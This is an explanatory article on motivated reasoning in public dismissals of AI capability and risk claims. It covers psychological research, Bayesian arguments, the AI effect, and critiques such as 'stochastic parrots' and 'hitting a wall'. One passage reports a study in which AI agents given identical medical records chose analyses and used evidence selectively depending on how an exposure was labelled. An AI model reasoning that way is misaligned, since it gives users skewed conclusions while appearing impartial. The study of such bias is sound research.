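# Motivated reasoning in public dismissals of AI risks and capabilities

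## What motivated reasoning is, and what it means to dismiss AI

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in judgements about health, politics and the self. The idea now comes up regularly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). When someone dismisses a report that an AI system has done something remarkable, or a warning that such systems could become dangerous, critics often reply that the person does not want it to be true because it threatens a job, a political outlook or the sense that human minds are special. People who warn about AI and people who sell it are accused of the opposite, wanting such claims to be true.

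An accusation of motivated reasoning is a claim about why someone holds a belief, so it is harder to establish than a claim that the belief is wrong. In *The Truth About Denial*, the philosopher Adrian Bardon (2020) sets three conditions for saying that someone is "in denial": they have little reason to hold the belief, they have encountered good reasons to doubt it, and they would not hold it without an emotional need. Showing that someone is wrong about AI, even stubbornly wrong, establishes at most the first two conditions.

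### Goals and justifications

Most later research on motivated reasoning starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular answer.

Accuracy goals usually make people more careful. In a simulated murder trial run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants who expected to justify their views to others relied less on the evidence they saw first. This expectation helped only if they had it before seeing the evidence, apparently because they needed to be careful while reading. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) points out that a person may badly want to be right and also badly want a certain result, which is a directional goal, and that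 researchers normally keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal dominates. Kunda suspected that the combination could be worse than a directional goal alone, since someone with a lot riding on the answer may put the extra effort into defending the answer they like, but nobody had tested this properly when she wrote.

Her central claim is that a directional goal can sway people's conclusions only as far as they can plausibly justify them. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, searching memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. They feel objective because they don't realize that the search is one-sided, and that with a different goal they would have remembered other facts and perhaps argued the opposite. If they find too little support, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

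An experiment that Kunda ran with William Klein shows both the bias and its limits. Participants were about to play a history trivia game and saw a sample of another player's answers, all of them correct. Some expected to have this man as a partner and some as an opponent. The future partners rated his ability higher. The future opponents still rated him above average because his score was perfect, but they decided that the average student would also do well and that luck played a larger part in the task. People who want to discount an AI's exam results can likewise argue that the test was easy or that the system was lucky in its questions. Either may be true in a given case, which makes both arguments useful to someone looking for a reason to dismiss the result.

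The shifts in these experiments are often modest. Students who had agreed to endorse a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, but they remained opposed. The bias can also be absent when people have little information. In one study, men who expected to go on a date with a woman rated her no more favourably than men who expected only a brief meeting. Kunda attributes this to the men knowing only details such as her preferences in food and colours. Her theory therefore implies that bias is greatest where the evidence is rich and mixed. AI fits that description because a system that succeeds at one hard task will often fail at another that looks easier, so observers can find true examples to cite whether they want AI to be capable or not.

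### The duller explanation

In the 1970s, critics of this research observed that nearly all its results could also be explained without appealing to people's wishes, because people doubt claims that conflict with what they already believe. For example, smokers in a 1965 study found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. They may not have wanted to believe it, or they may have already thought smoking was fairly safe, in which case some resistance would be expected.

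Two terms from probability theory make the second explanation precise. A *prior* is how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing a new piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

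Suppose that a new test result is ten times as probable if AI will soon do most programming work as it is if AI will not. A reader who began at even odds should end at about 91 per cent. A reader who began at 1 per cent should end at about 9 per cent, and will still say that the claim is probably false. Both have treated the evidence correctly. (Where the 1 per cent came from is a separate matter, and a wish may have had a hand in it years before.)

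In a 1987 experiment, Kunda tried to separate the effects of motive and prior belief. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine but whom the article did not threaten, or among women when the article described the risk as minor. Prior belief does not easily explain that pattern, but participants already had their caffeine habits, and heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. Kunda thought the overall case for directional bias was strong, but she called the case for her proposed mechanism, a biased memory search, "by no means ironclad". Thirty-five years later, Hutmacher and colleagues still list how to tell whether a measured bias comes from a motive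 among the field's open questions.

### Lying, ignorance and confirmation bias

Unlike liars, motivated reasoners believe what they say. Bardon contrasts a tobacco executive who has come to believe that the harms of smoking remain unproven with one who says so publicly but knows better. An AI executive who plays down a danger could be doing either, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

Ignorance is also different from denial, which, as Bardon uses the word, requires some contact with the unwelcome facts. An early human who believed the Earth was the unmoving centre of the universe was merely uninformed. Similarly, someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, found it poor and has not looked since is out of date, and may only need a demonstration. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because people can avoid looking because they fear what they would find.

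Motivated reasoning is most often confused with confirmation bias, which the psychologist Raymond Nickerson defines in *Confirmation Bias* (1998) as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis. Confirmation bias need not involve any wish for the belief to be true. It appears, for example, in a task devised by Peter Wason in which people have no stake in the answer. The experimenter gives them the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asks them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. People typically guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only triplets that fit that guess. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", the experimenter says yes to every proposal, and they never learn that their guess was too narrow.

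Motives may bias reasoning through this same habit. Kunda suggests that a wish may only affect which question people ask themselves ("Is the method used in this research faulty?"), and that they then reach their answer through ordinary one-sided testing. Consistent with this, people judge research on the deterrent effect of capital punishment more harshly when it contradicts their own view, and telling them to be objective does not help. Asking them how they would have judged the same study had it found the opposite removes the bias. So a person can be badly biased in reasoning about AI, with or without a motive, while wanting very much to be fair.

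### Two kinds of motive

Wishful thinking is motivated reasoning in which a person judges something more likely because it would be pleasant, or less likely because it would be frightening. In a 1951 experiment, children knew how many picture cards a pack held, but more of them expected to draw a picture card when it would win them a point than when it would lose them a point. Bardon uses the phrase more narrowly, for hopeful beliefs that strong evidence has not yet contradicted. Here the phrase covers both senses.

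Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that defends beliefs tied to a person's membership in a group or sense of who they are. The term comes from the law professor Dan Kahan, who studied it in experiments on politically contested facts. The person is protecting their standing among friends and allies, or their self-image, and may find the belief itself uncomfortable.

Real cases do not always fit one category. A coffee drinker who rejects bad news about coffee may be defending a pleasure. Hutmacher and colleagues describe another possibility, that the news offends because drinking coffee is part of the person's identity. They consider it unsettled whether all motivated reasoning comes down to identity. The same question arises with a programmer who insists that AI cannot write good software, since both a salary and an identity as a programmer are at stake.

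### What people dismiss, and how

A *capability claim* is a claim about what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. A *risk claim* is a claim that AI may cause serious harm, up to human extinction. A person can accept one and reject the other. A company director might expect AI to outperform most office workers within five years and be confident that it will remain under human control. A nurse might think that chatbots understand nothing and therefore fear that patients will die if a hospital lets one decide who needs urgent care.

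Unlike the nurse's fear, which depends on AI being weak, the gravest risk claims depend on AI being strong. A system that cannot plan or act competently won't overpower anyone. People who find talk of extinction unbearable, or just embarrassing, can therefore dismiss the risk indirectly, by persuading themselves that the capability claim is false. On Kunda's account, this route would be attractive because examples of AI failing are easy to find.

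Any judgement about AI capability needs a date. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved some long-standing open problems in mathematics, though their abilities remain uneven across kinds of task.

*Dismissal*, as used here, means rejecting a claim without engaging with the main evidence for it. *Scepticism* means doubting a claim for stated reasons that evidence could overturn. If a model is reported to have passed a difficult exam, a sceptic might suspect that the questions had leaked into its training data, but would accept the result if the model did as well on newly written questions. Someone who says only "it's just text prediction" has dismissed the report, though the same phrase could open a serious argument about what text prediction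 can and cannot achieve.

Both terms describe how people treat evidence without explaining why. People often dismiss a claim only because they lack time or already think it very unlikely, and most people rightly ignore most of the extraordinary claims they come across. A sceptic can also choose excellent reasons because they support a comfortable conclusion.

### An old accusation

The suspicion that people reject the idea of thinking machines because they dread it is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1950) gave the name "Heads in the Sand" to the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." He admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but thought the feeling affected most of those who considered the matter, since humans like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation. He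 expected this feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who prize the power of thought and base their belief in human superiority on it. In present terms, he was describing wishful thinking mixed with identity-protective cognition.

Turing thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting. He offered consolation instead, joking that the sufferer might perhaps look for it in the transmigration of souls. He was diagnosing his opponents' motives without saying how he knew them. He also made an observation that is easier to check, that people who held this objection, or the theological one he had discussed just before it, would probably take no interest in any criteria for a thinking machine. That lack of interest is close to dismissal as defined above.

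Turing was more generous to another group, who granted that machines could do many things but insisted that none would ever tell right from wrong, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do some other particular thing. He suggested that they were generalising from the machines they knew. A person in 1950 had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and naturally concluded that machines in general were like that. This reasoning misled people about computers, but the error came from outdated experience rather than wishful thinking. The first well-known discussion of why people disbelieve in machine intelligence therefore includes both a motivated explanation and an unmotivated one.

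Turing also saw that success might not persuade anyone. If someone explained how a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things, he wrote, the explanation would make little impression, because people would think the method, being mechanical, "really rather base". Researchers later named this pattern the AI effect: a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. It had long passed for a test of intellect, but after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that the machine had won by brute calculation and understood nothing. Reading printed text and recognising speech went the same way. A line known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". (The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin have since reused the name "AI effect" for an experimental finding about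 which traits people consider essentially human.)

The AI effect, which many people see as simply moving the goalposts to protect human pride, can also be a reasonable change of mind. Before anyone had built a strong chess program, it was fair to guess that playing well required general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, was good evidence that it does not, and it is reasonable to drop chess as a test for that reason. But motivated reasoning is hard to rule out because the word "intelligence" is so loosely defined. Kunda reviews a study by David Dunning and colleagues, which found that people rate themselves above average mainly on traits vague enough for each person to define in a flattering way, and that the tendency shrinks when the researchers supply a definition. Someone who says that a machine is not really intelligent, but has never said what would count,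 is similarly free to choose a definition that suits them.

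## How to tell a motivated dismissal from a reasoned one

Two people can watch the same demonstration of an AI system and reach very different conclusions, even if neither wants a particular conclusion to be true. This can happen under Bayes' rule, which multiplies a person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds (the odds after the evidence).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new AI system can keep a small company's accounts without help. The developer then publishes a demonstration in which the system does a month's accounts correctly. The reader thinks the chance of seeing a demonstration this good is 80 per cent if the system can do the job and 20 per cent if it can't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 1 to 1, so the reader should now put the chance at 50 per cent.

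A second reader also starts at 20 per cent but thinks there is an even chance that the developer cherry-picked the demonstration. A cherry-picked demonstration would look this good with probability 0.8 whether or not the claim was true. The probability of such a demonstration if the claim is false is therefore the average of 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and the second reader moves only to about 29 per cent. The two readers disagree only about how developers choose what to publish, though the first may find the second stubborn. The record of past demonstrations could help to settle that disagreement.

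The second reader also trusts the developer less after the demonstration. By the same arithmetic, this reader's estimate of the chance that it was cherry-picked rises from 50 to about 71 per cent, because an honest demonstration would probably have gone badly if the claim is as unlikely as this reader thinks. A reader who started with the same suspicion but thought the claim 80 per cent likely to be true would raise that estimate only to 54 per cent. So doubters will find a demonstration more suspicious than believers do, even if nobody cares about the outcome.

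A third reader, a bookkeeper, has no suspicions about the demonstration but would hate the claim to be true. Suppose this dislike multiplies the bookkeeper's odds on the claim by 0.4. If it takes effect only when the demonstration appears, the bookkeeper goes from 20 to 29 per cent, as the second reader did. If it has been at work for years, the bookkeeper goes from 9 to 29 per cent, as an unmotivated person who began at 9 would.

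*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, a formal paper by the political scientist Andrew Little, proves a general version of this. In Little's model, anyone whose beliefs reflect both accuracy and a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Comparing how two groups respond to information therefore cannot reveal which of them has a motive. Showing that a Bayesian could have arrived at a dismissal is also a weak defense of it, because a motivated reasoner could have arrived at it too.

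### The dispute over the experiments

James Druckman and Mary McGrath described this problem in 2019 for beliefs about climate change. Many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus, and researchers had often attributed this to motivated reasoning. But a conservative who thinks climate scientists are untrustworthy and some right-wing commentators are reliable could reject the consensus while sincerely trying to be right. That trust may be misplaced, but it is still a belief about sources, like the second reader's belief about demonstrations.

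Many experiments were designed to get round this problem. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined the results of 51 of them, with over 18,000 participants in total. Participants judged information that was identical except for whether it favoured their own political side. The average correlation between favourable content and favourable judgement was 0.245, and it was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

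Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the two usual experimental designs for studying motivated reasoning change more than the motive. One design describes the same research methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. The other attributes the same proposal to a friendly or a hostile party. Both also change how well the material fits what participants already believe, which alone would alter a fair-minded person's judgement. Scientists rightly scrutinise a study more closely when it contradicts a well-established result. People also find it harder to judge the logic of an argument when they disbelieve its conclusion, even one as neutral as "Mice are insects".

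One reply is that the prior beliefs themselves came from motivated reasoning. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, accepts that this may be true but argues that the experiments can't show it, because they provide no evidence about where participants got those beliefs. Williams still thinks that motives bias partisans, but on other grounds. A researcher with enough ingenuity can make almost any behaviour look like an honest search for truth by attributing the right beliefs to participants. Scientists should therefore consider whether a theory is simpler than its rivals, explains more findings and predicts surprising ones, as well as whether it fits the data. Williams's own theory is that supporters of a party become its unpaid press secretaries, which would explain why they sometimes favour beliefs that they find distressing. These criteria are a reasonable way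 to choose between general theories, but they don't help much with a particular critic of AI, about whom there may be only a few articles to go on.

*Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (Ditto, Celniker and colleagues, 2024) concludes that both motives and ordinary cognition contribute to partisan bias. It suggests that researchers measure what predicts the bias instead of arguing about whether partisans are irrational. Doing so requires studies in which the two causes would produce different results.

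### Designs that can isolate a motive

The most direct way to test for motivated reasoning is to give people a motive at random. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* reports that scholars now mostly agree that a test must manipulate the motive itself. Tyler Hubeny and colleagues did this in an experiment with over 600 Americans, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* A bogus personality test randomly assigned each person to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, and they then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true. People more readily accepted statements that flattered their own team, although random assignment meant that the teams could not have differed systematically in what they knew about either country.

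This is good evidence that a motive can bias judgement without any difference in prior belief. It cannot show how strongly a motive acts when a salary or a life's work is at stake, because experimenters cannot assign those stakes. Threats involving AI raise another difficulty. If an experimenter tells half of a group of accountants that AI will soon replace them, those accountants are threatened, but they also learn that somebody thinks AI is good at accounting. A clean test needs a threat that gives no information about the claim being judged. Experimenters have started to use this approach to study how professionals, including physicians in Denmark, judge AI.

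Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to use realistic information. Their test relies on the fact that the order in which a Bayesian learns things makes no difference to the final belief. They assigned people at random to argue for or against a ballot proposition. Some learned their side before reading the background information and some only afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Everyone had the same information by the end, so the extra gap suggests that having a side changed how people read it. (Order can affect memory for other reasons, which the experimenters tried to limit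 but could not exclude.)

Most public dismissals of AI come from people arguing in columns, interviews and debates. Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time making a case. If so, the same would hold for people on every side who argue about AI for a living.

An experimenter can show everyone the same text and vary only the name attached to it. Any difference in ratings must come from the label, but it may not come from a motive, because a label is also information. In another experiment, Little and Nunnari told people which party's politicians had endorsed a proposition. An endorsement from their own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason to support the proposition did. But it made no difference whether people saw the endorsement before or after the reasons,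 so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how they read the reasons. They may have thought that their party usually backs good policies.

The same ambiguity affects the *label penalty*, the drop in rating when readers hear that identical work came from AI instead of a person. A reader who marks down an essay for this reason may want writing to remain a human art, or may remember chatbots inventing references. Feedback can help separate the two explanations. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants at first gave too much weight to sources from their own party, but with feedback they learned to trust whichever sources proved accurate. If readers had checked many AI-written essays, found the references sound, and still marked the next one down for its references, past experience would be a poor explanation for the penalty.

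People sometimes give a survey the answer that supports their side without quite believing it, or answer carelessly. If paying for correct answers narrows the gap between two groups' answers, part of the gap came from insincerity or carelessness. If the gap remains, the groups may have different priors, or motivated reasoning may have convinced people so fully that they would bet on their conclusions. In *Facts Over Partisanship*, payment made no difference to how people learned, apparently because they already wanted to be right.

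A bet pays out only if the outcome is known in time for the winner to collect. A sceptic and an enthusiast can bet on whether an AI system will pass a given accountancy exam by next June, but they cannot usefully bet on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened.

Tappin and colleagues criticised designs that reverse which conclusion is welcome, but two versions answer much of the criticism. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) had some participants rate the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results. These ratings served as an impartial benchmark for those of participants who already knew the results. Across four studies with 4,010 participants, knowing the results biased people's ratings towards what they wanted to be true and, separately, towards what they already believed. Celniker and Ditto did not assign the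 preferences, though, so people with strong preferences may also have differed in unmeasured ways.

Blinding is easy to copy outside the laboratory. Before an AI system takes an exam, a doubter and a believer can each say whether the exam is fair and what score would impress them. Either of them may still find a real flaw in the exam after a result they dislike, but they will have to explain why they missed it earlier.

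*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) goes further and removes the evidence altogether. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on crime, climate science, refugees and other political topics, giving for each a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it, and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

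Someone who thinks their estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low must also think that True News would say "above" with probability 1/2. Fake News would say "above" with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the message contains no information about its source. Priors about the topic cannot help explain a difference in trust, because each person's estimate already takes them into account.

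Participants nonetheless rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was larger among stronger partisans and appeared again in a second sample a year later. Participants' trust in messages on neutral topics fell between their trust in messages that suited their party and in those that did not. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that would have corrected them.

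This is the strongest evidence here that wishes distort judgement in a way that priors cannot explain. Nine points is enough to matter when repeated over many pieces of news, but it would not by itself turn an open-minded person into someone who rejects everything. Little and Nunnari add that most information does not come with a known probability of being right. An argument over an AI demonstration is much closer to the case of the second reader, where people can honestly disagree about the likelihood ratio.

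### Judging a single person

These experiments measure group averages. If bookkeepers on average trusted good news about AI 9 points less than they should, that would not show that any particular bookkeeper was biased.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, shows what better evidence about an individual might look like, although the individuals are AI systems. Yang gave four AI agents identical made-up medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination, or an unnamed substance. The agents concluded that it was harmful most often when it was labelled as alcohol and least often when it was labelled as vaccination. Prior beliefs could explain this difference, so Yang also examined the agents' logs. In some cases, changing only the label had led them to run more analyses, choose different statistical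 methods, or use the evidence selectively to support what they already believed. Yang calls this motivated reasoning, but the definition does not require the agent to want a particular conclusion, so in this report's terms it is closer to confirmation bias.

A columnist's motives can't be observed directly, but there is often a published record that can show whether they apply the same standards to evidence for and against AI capabilities. A columnist who accepts an anecdote about a chatbot's blunder but demands a controlled trial when a chatbot does well is treating evidence unequally, unlike one who has always ignored anecdotes. Unequal treatment shows bias, but the bias may come from a strong prior rather than from what the columnist wants to be true. It would be easier to attribute the bias to a motive if it changed with the columnist's stakes, for instance if they became more receptive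 to the same kind of evidence after leaving a profession threatened by AI.

Someone can accept strong evidence and still have a motive to dismiss it. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) studied Partygate, the scandal over parties held by British government staff during the COVID-19 lockdowns. A damaging video came out unexpectedly during a national survey, and even supporters of the governing party then judged the government's performance more harshly. Onishi argues that partisans have little room for motivated reasoning when the evidence is clear, the misconduct is serious, and it is obvious who was responsible. This fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as they can justify them. A motive will therefore be hardest to see when the evidence is overwhelming and most influential when it is mixed, which is also when honest people disagree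 most.

### What a motive does to an argument

Showing that someone has a motive for dismissing a claim about AI does not show that the dismissal is wrong. Rejecting (or accepting) a claim because of where it came from is a mistake called the *genetic fallacy*. Suppose a bookkeeper who dreads losing work publishes ten sets of accounts that he says an AI system got wrong. Anyone with the training can check whether the errors are there, and the bookkeeper's fears have no bearing on the result.

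Testimony is different, because the listener has to rely on the speaker. If the bookkeeper says only "I've tried these systems and they're useless", it matters whether they would have said so even if the systems were useful. Suppose a disinterested expert would call a system useless with probability 0.9 if it is, and 0.1 if it is not. That testimony has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should move a listener from even odds to 90 per cent. Suppose the worried bookkeeper would say it with probability 0.95 if the system is useless, and 0.5 if it is not. The ratio is then 1.9, and the listener should move only to about 66 per cent.

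The bookkeeper's word is still evidence for the claim, but weaker evidence. Even a witness who would say the same thing whatever the truth gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the listener's belief unchanged. It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude that AI must be good at accounting because a frightened bookkeeper denies it. If the same bookkeeper reports that the system works well, the listener should take that very seriously. On these numbers, the likelihood ratio for that report is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, slightly higher than for the disinterested expert.

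Real arguments usually contain some testimony. Even if the ten sets of accounts are genuine, the bookkeeper may have left out ninety others that the system got right. A motive is a reason to ask how someone chose their examples, just as the second reader reasonably asked how the developer chose the demonstration. Once somebody has answered that question, for instance by checking a random sample, the motive is no longer relevant.

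### A charge that fits everyone

Accusations of motivated reasoning are easy to make up. Critics can accuse an AI executive of wanting to sell the product without interference if he calls talk of extinction overblown, or of wanting to make the product sound powerful if he warns of extinction. People who warn about AI for a living also have standing and income to protect. Similar accusations could be made in debates about climate change or nuclear war. If a motive would explain either statement equally well, it doesn't help us tell why the speaker made the one they did.

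This objection defeats the casual form of the charge, but it has much less force when the person making the charge also makes a prediction that could fail. Thaler specified which answer supporters of each party would prefer on each of nine political topics. The results could have contradicted this, and on one of the nine the effect was not clearly above zero. A similar prediction about livelihoods would be that bookkeepers doubt claims about AI bookkeeping more than claims about AI translation, while translators do the reverse. However, expertise would produce the same pattern, since people know the hidden difficulties of their own trade. One could therefore compare bookkeepers in mid-career with those about to retire, who know at least as much and have less to lose. Equal doubt in both groups would seriously weaken the livelihood explanation. Greater doubt in the younger group would give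 it some support, though the two generations will differ in other ways too.

A charge of motivated reasoning can still have merit when both sides have motives. One side may be more biased than the other, and one may be right, so the truth need not lie halfway between them. But an accuser should expect to face the same test, especially since Ditto and colleagues found about as much bias among liberals as among conservatives.

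Accusing someone of motivated reasoning may also make debate worse, even when the accusation is correct. Most people would hear "you only believe that because you're scared" as an insult. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* gives this worry some support. It reports experiments on the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, in which a hostile setting made partisans less open to evidence. Ganuza and Ramos (2026), in *Denialism and Cognitive Errors?*, add that treating the rejection of evidence as a mental error blames individual character, when people often reject evidence to fit in with those around them. Wanting friends' approval is a directional goal in Kunda's sense, so this explanation competes with motivated reasoning less than Ganuza and Ramos suppose. But they fairly criticize how people use the idea against their opponents.

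Raising the subject of bias does not have to backfire. In the University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, Diogo Ferrari describes an experiment in which some of 798 American adults read a short warning that relying too heavily on party endorsements can mislead. Among Republicans, the warning cut the effect of a Republican endorsement by 13.8 percentage points. The equivalent drop among Democrats was 6 points and less certain, and under some conditions the warning had no significant effect. The warning was about parties and voters in general and accused no one in particular. Someone who suspects a motive behind a dismissal of AI could similarly ask everyone in the argument, themselves included, what result would change their mind.

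## The arguments that dismissals rely on, and how they have fared

People who doubt that AI is powerful or dangerous usually give reasons, and if a reason is good enough, we don't need a motive to explain the belief. Their arguments about capability are easier to judge because they implied predictions, many of which can now be checked. Their arguments about risk mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet, so the best available test is to check whether the premises are sound.

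### "Stochastic parrots"

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model strings pieces of language together based on how those pieces combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning".

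Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the underlying argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns which messages tend to follow which, until it can impersonate an islander in small talk. Then the other islander asks how to fend off a bear with sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

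Philosophers can still dispute whether a system that learns only from text grasps meaning. But the parrot argument also implies that such a system will fail on problems unlike those it has read about, and that prediction has done badly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the model had no existing proof to copy. A defender of the parrot argument could answer that the proof recombines known techniques, but human mathematicians also produce original work that way.

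Current models also differ from those Bender and her colleagues described, since developers now train them on images and by trial and error as well as on text. Much of the 2021 paper was about other problems, such as biased training data and readers who see understanding in any fluent text, and later progress does not refute those parts.

### "Hitting a wall"

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning, the method behind language models, trains networks with many layers of simple units. Developers had found that networks got steadily better at predicting text as they were made larger, and many expected the trend to continue. Marcus replied that it was only an observed trend and might stop, and that predicting text well was different from understanding it. He thought further progress would require combining neural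 networks with explicit rules and symbols, as in conventional programs.

GPT-4, a much stronger model than its predecessors, came out a year later. One measure of progress since then is the length of software tasks that the best AI systems can complete in half of their attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to figures Williams cites from the research organisation METR, this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The first rate is a little over threefold growth a year, and the second is eightfold to sixteenfold. METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the work.

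A narrower version of Marcus's argument, about the limits of making models larger, has never been cleanly tested. Developers enlarged their models but also began training them on problems with checkable answers and letting them write and run programs, so nobody knows how far size alone would have taken them. But anyone who took the essay's title as a forecast would have been badly misled.

The psychologist Steven Pinker expressed similar doubts in 2019 and 2022, and again in 2023, when he wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) collects these statements. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worries about extinction, accepts that progress will level off eventually, but objects that nobody has a compelling argument for placing that point at the current level or just below human ability. That is a good reply to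 a confident prediction of a stall, but it does not show that progress will continue far beyond human ability.

### "No machine can do this"

Some critics name a particular task instead. Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not add up the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then another. During a debate in 2022, Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that models then could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. The same year, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors suggested that a system like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Current models easily handle both Pinker's 2023 example and the sentence about John.

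All of these critics inferred a permanent limit from a current failure. That inference works only if the failure comes from something about the machines that will not change. Marcus offered such a cause, the lack of explicit symbols, which makes his argument scepticism rather than dismissal. When machines later succeeded at his example, his theory should have lost some credibility.

A dismissal that cites an AI failure isn't necessarily much weaker once a later model gets that example right, because a developer can train a model on a published failure until it gives the right answer. Newly written problems are a better test. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets new ones every year, and AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance. Open research problems are better still, because nobody has the answers.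 Alexander says an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Despite these successes, machines still do some tasks poorly. A critic who names one and gives a date is making a claim that others can check.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Arguments against the most serious claims about AI risk have appeared mostly in newspapers, interviews and social media. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a 2023 survey by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy, catalogues many of them, but sorts them by the kind of mistaken thinking each supposedly involves, which assumes that they are mistaken. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three popular arguments as premises and conclusions before criticising them. It uses "existential risk" to mean the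 risk of human extinction.

One version of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does today. On this view, such talk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist.

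Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction causes any of the four effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the alarm. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. The inference from these effects to distraction is also weak, because it assumes that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another.

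In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the assumption that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

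This is good evidence against the idea that alarming stories crowd other worries out of readers' minds. It does not show whether years of such stories change how legislators, editors and funders spend their time. For that, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and by funding for organisations in the field, had held steady or grown. They call some of this evidence only suggestive and concede that there may be real trade-offs. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

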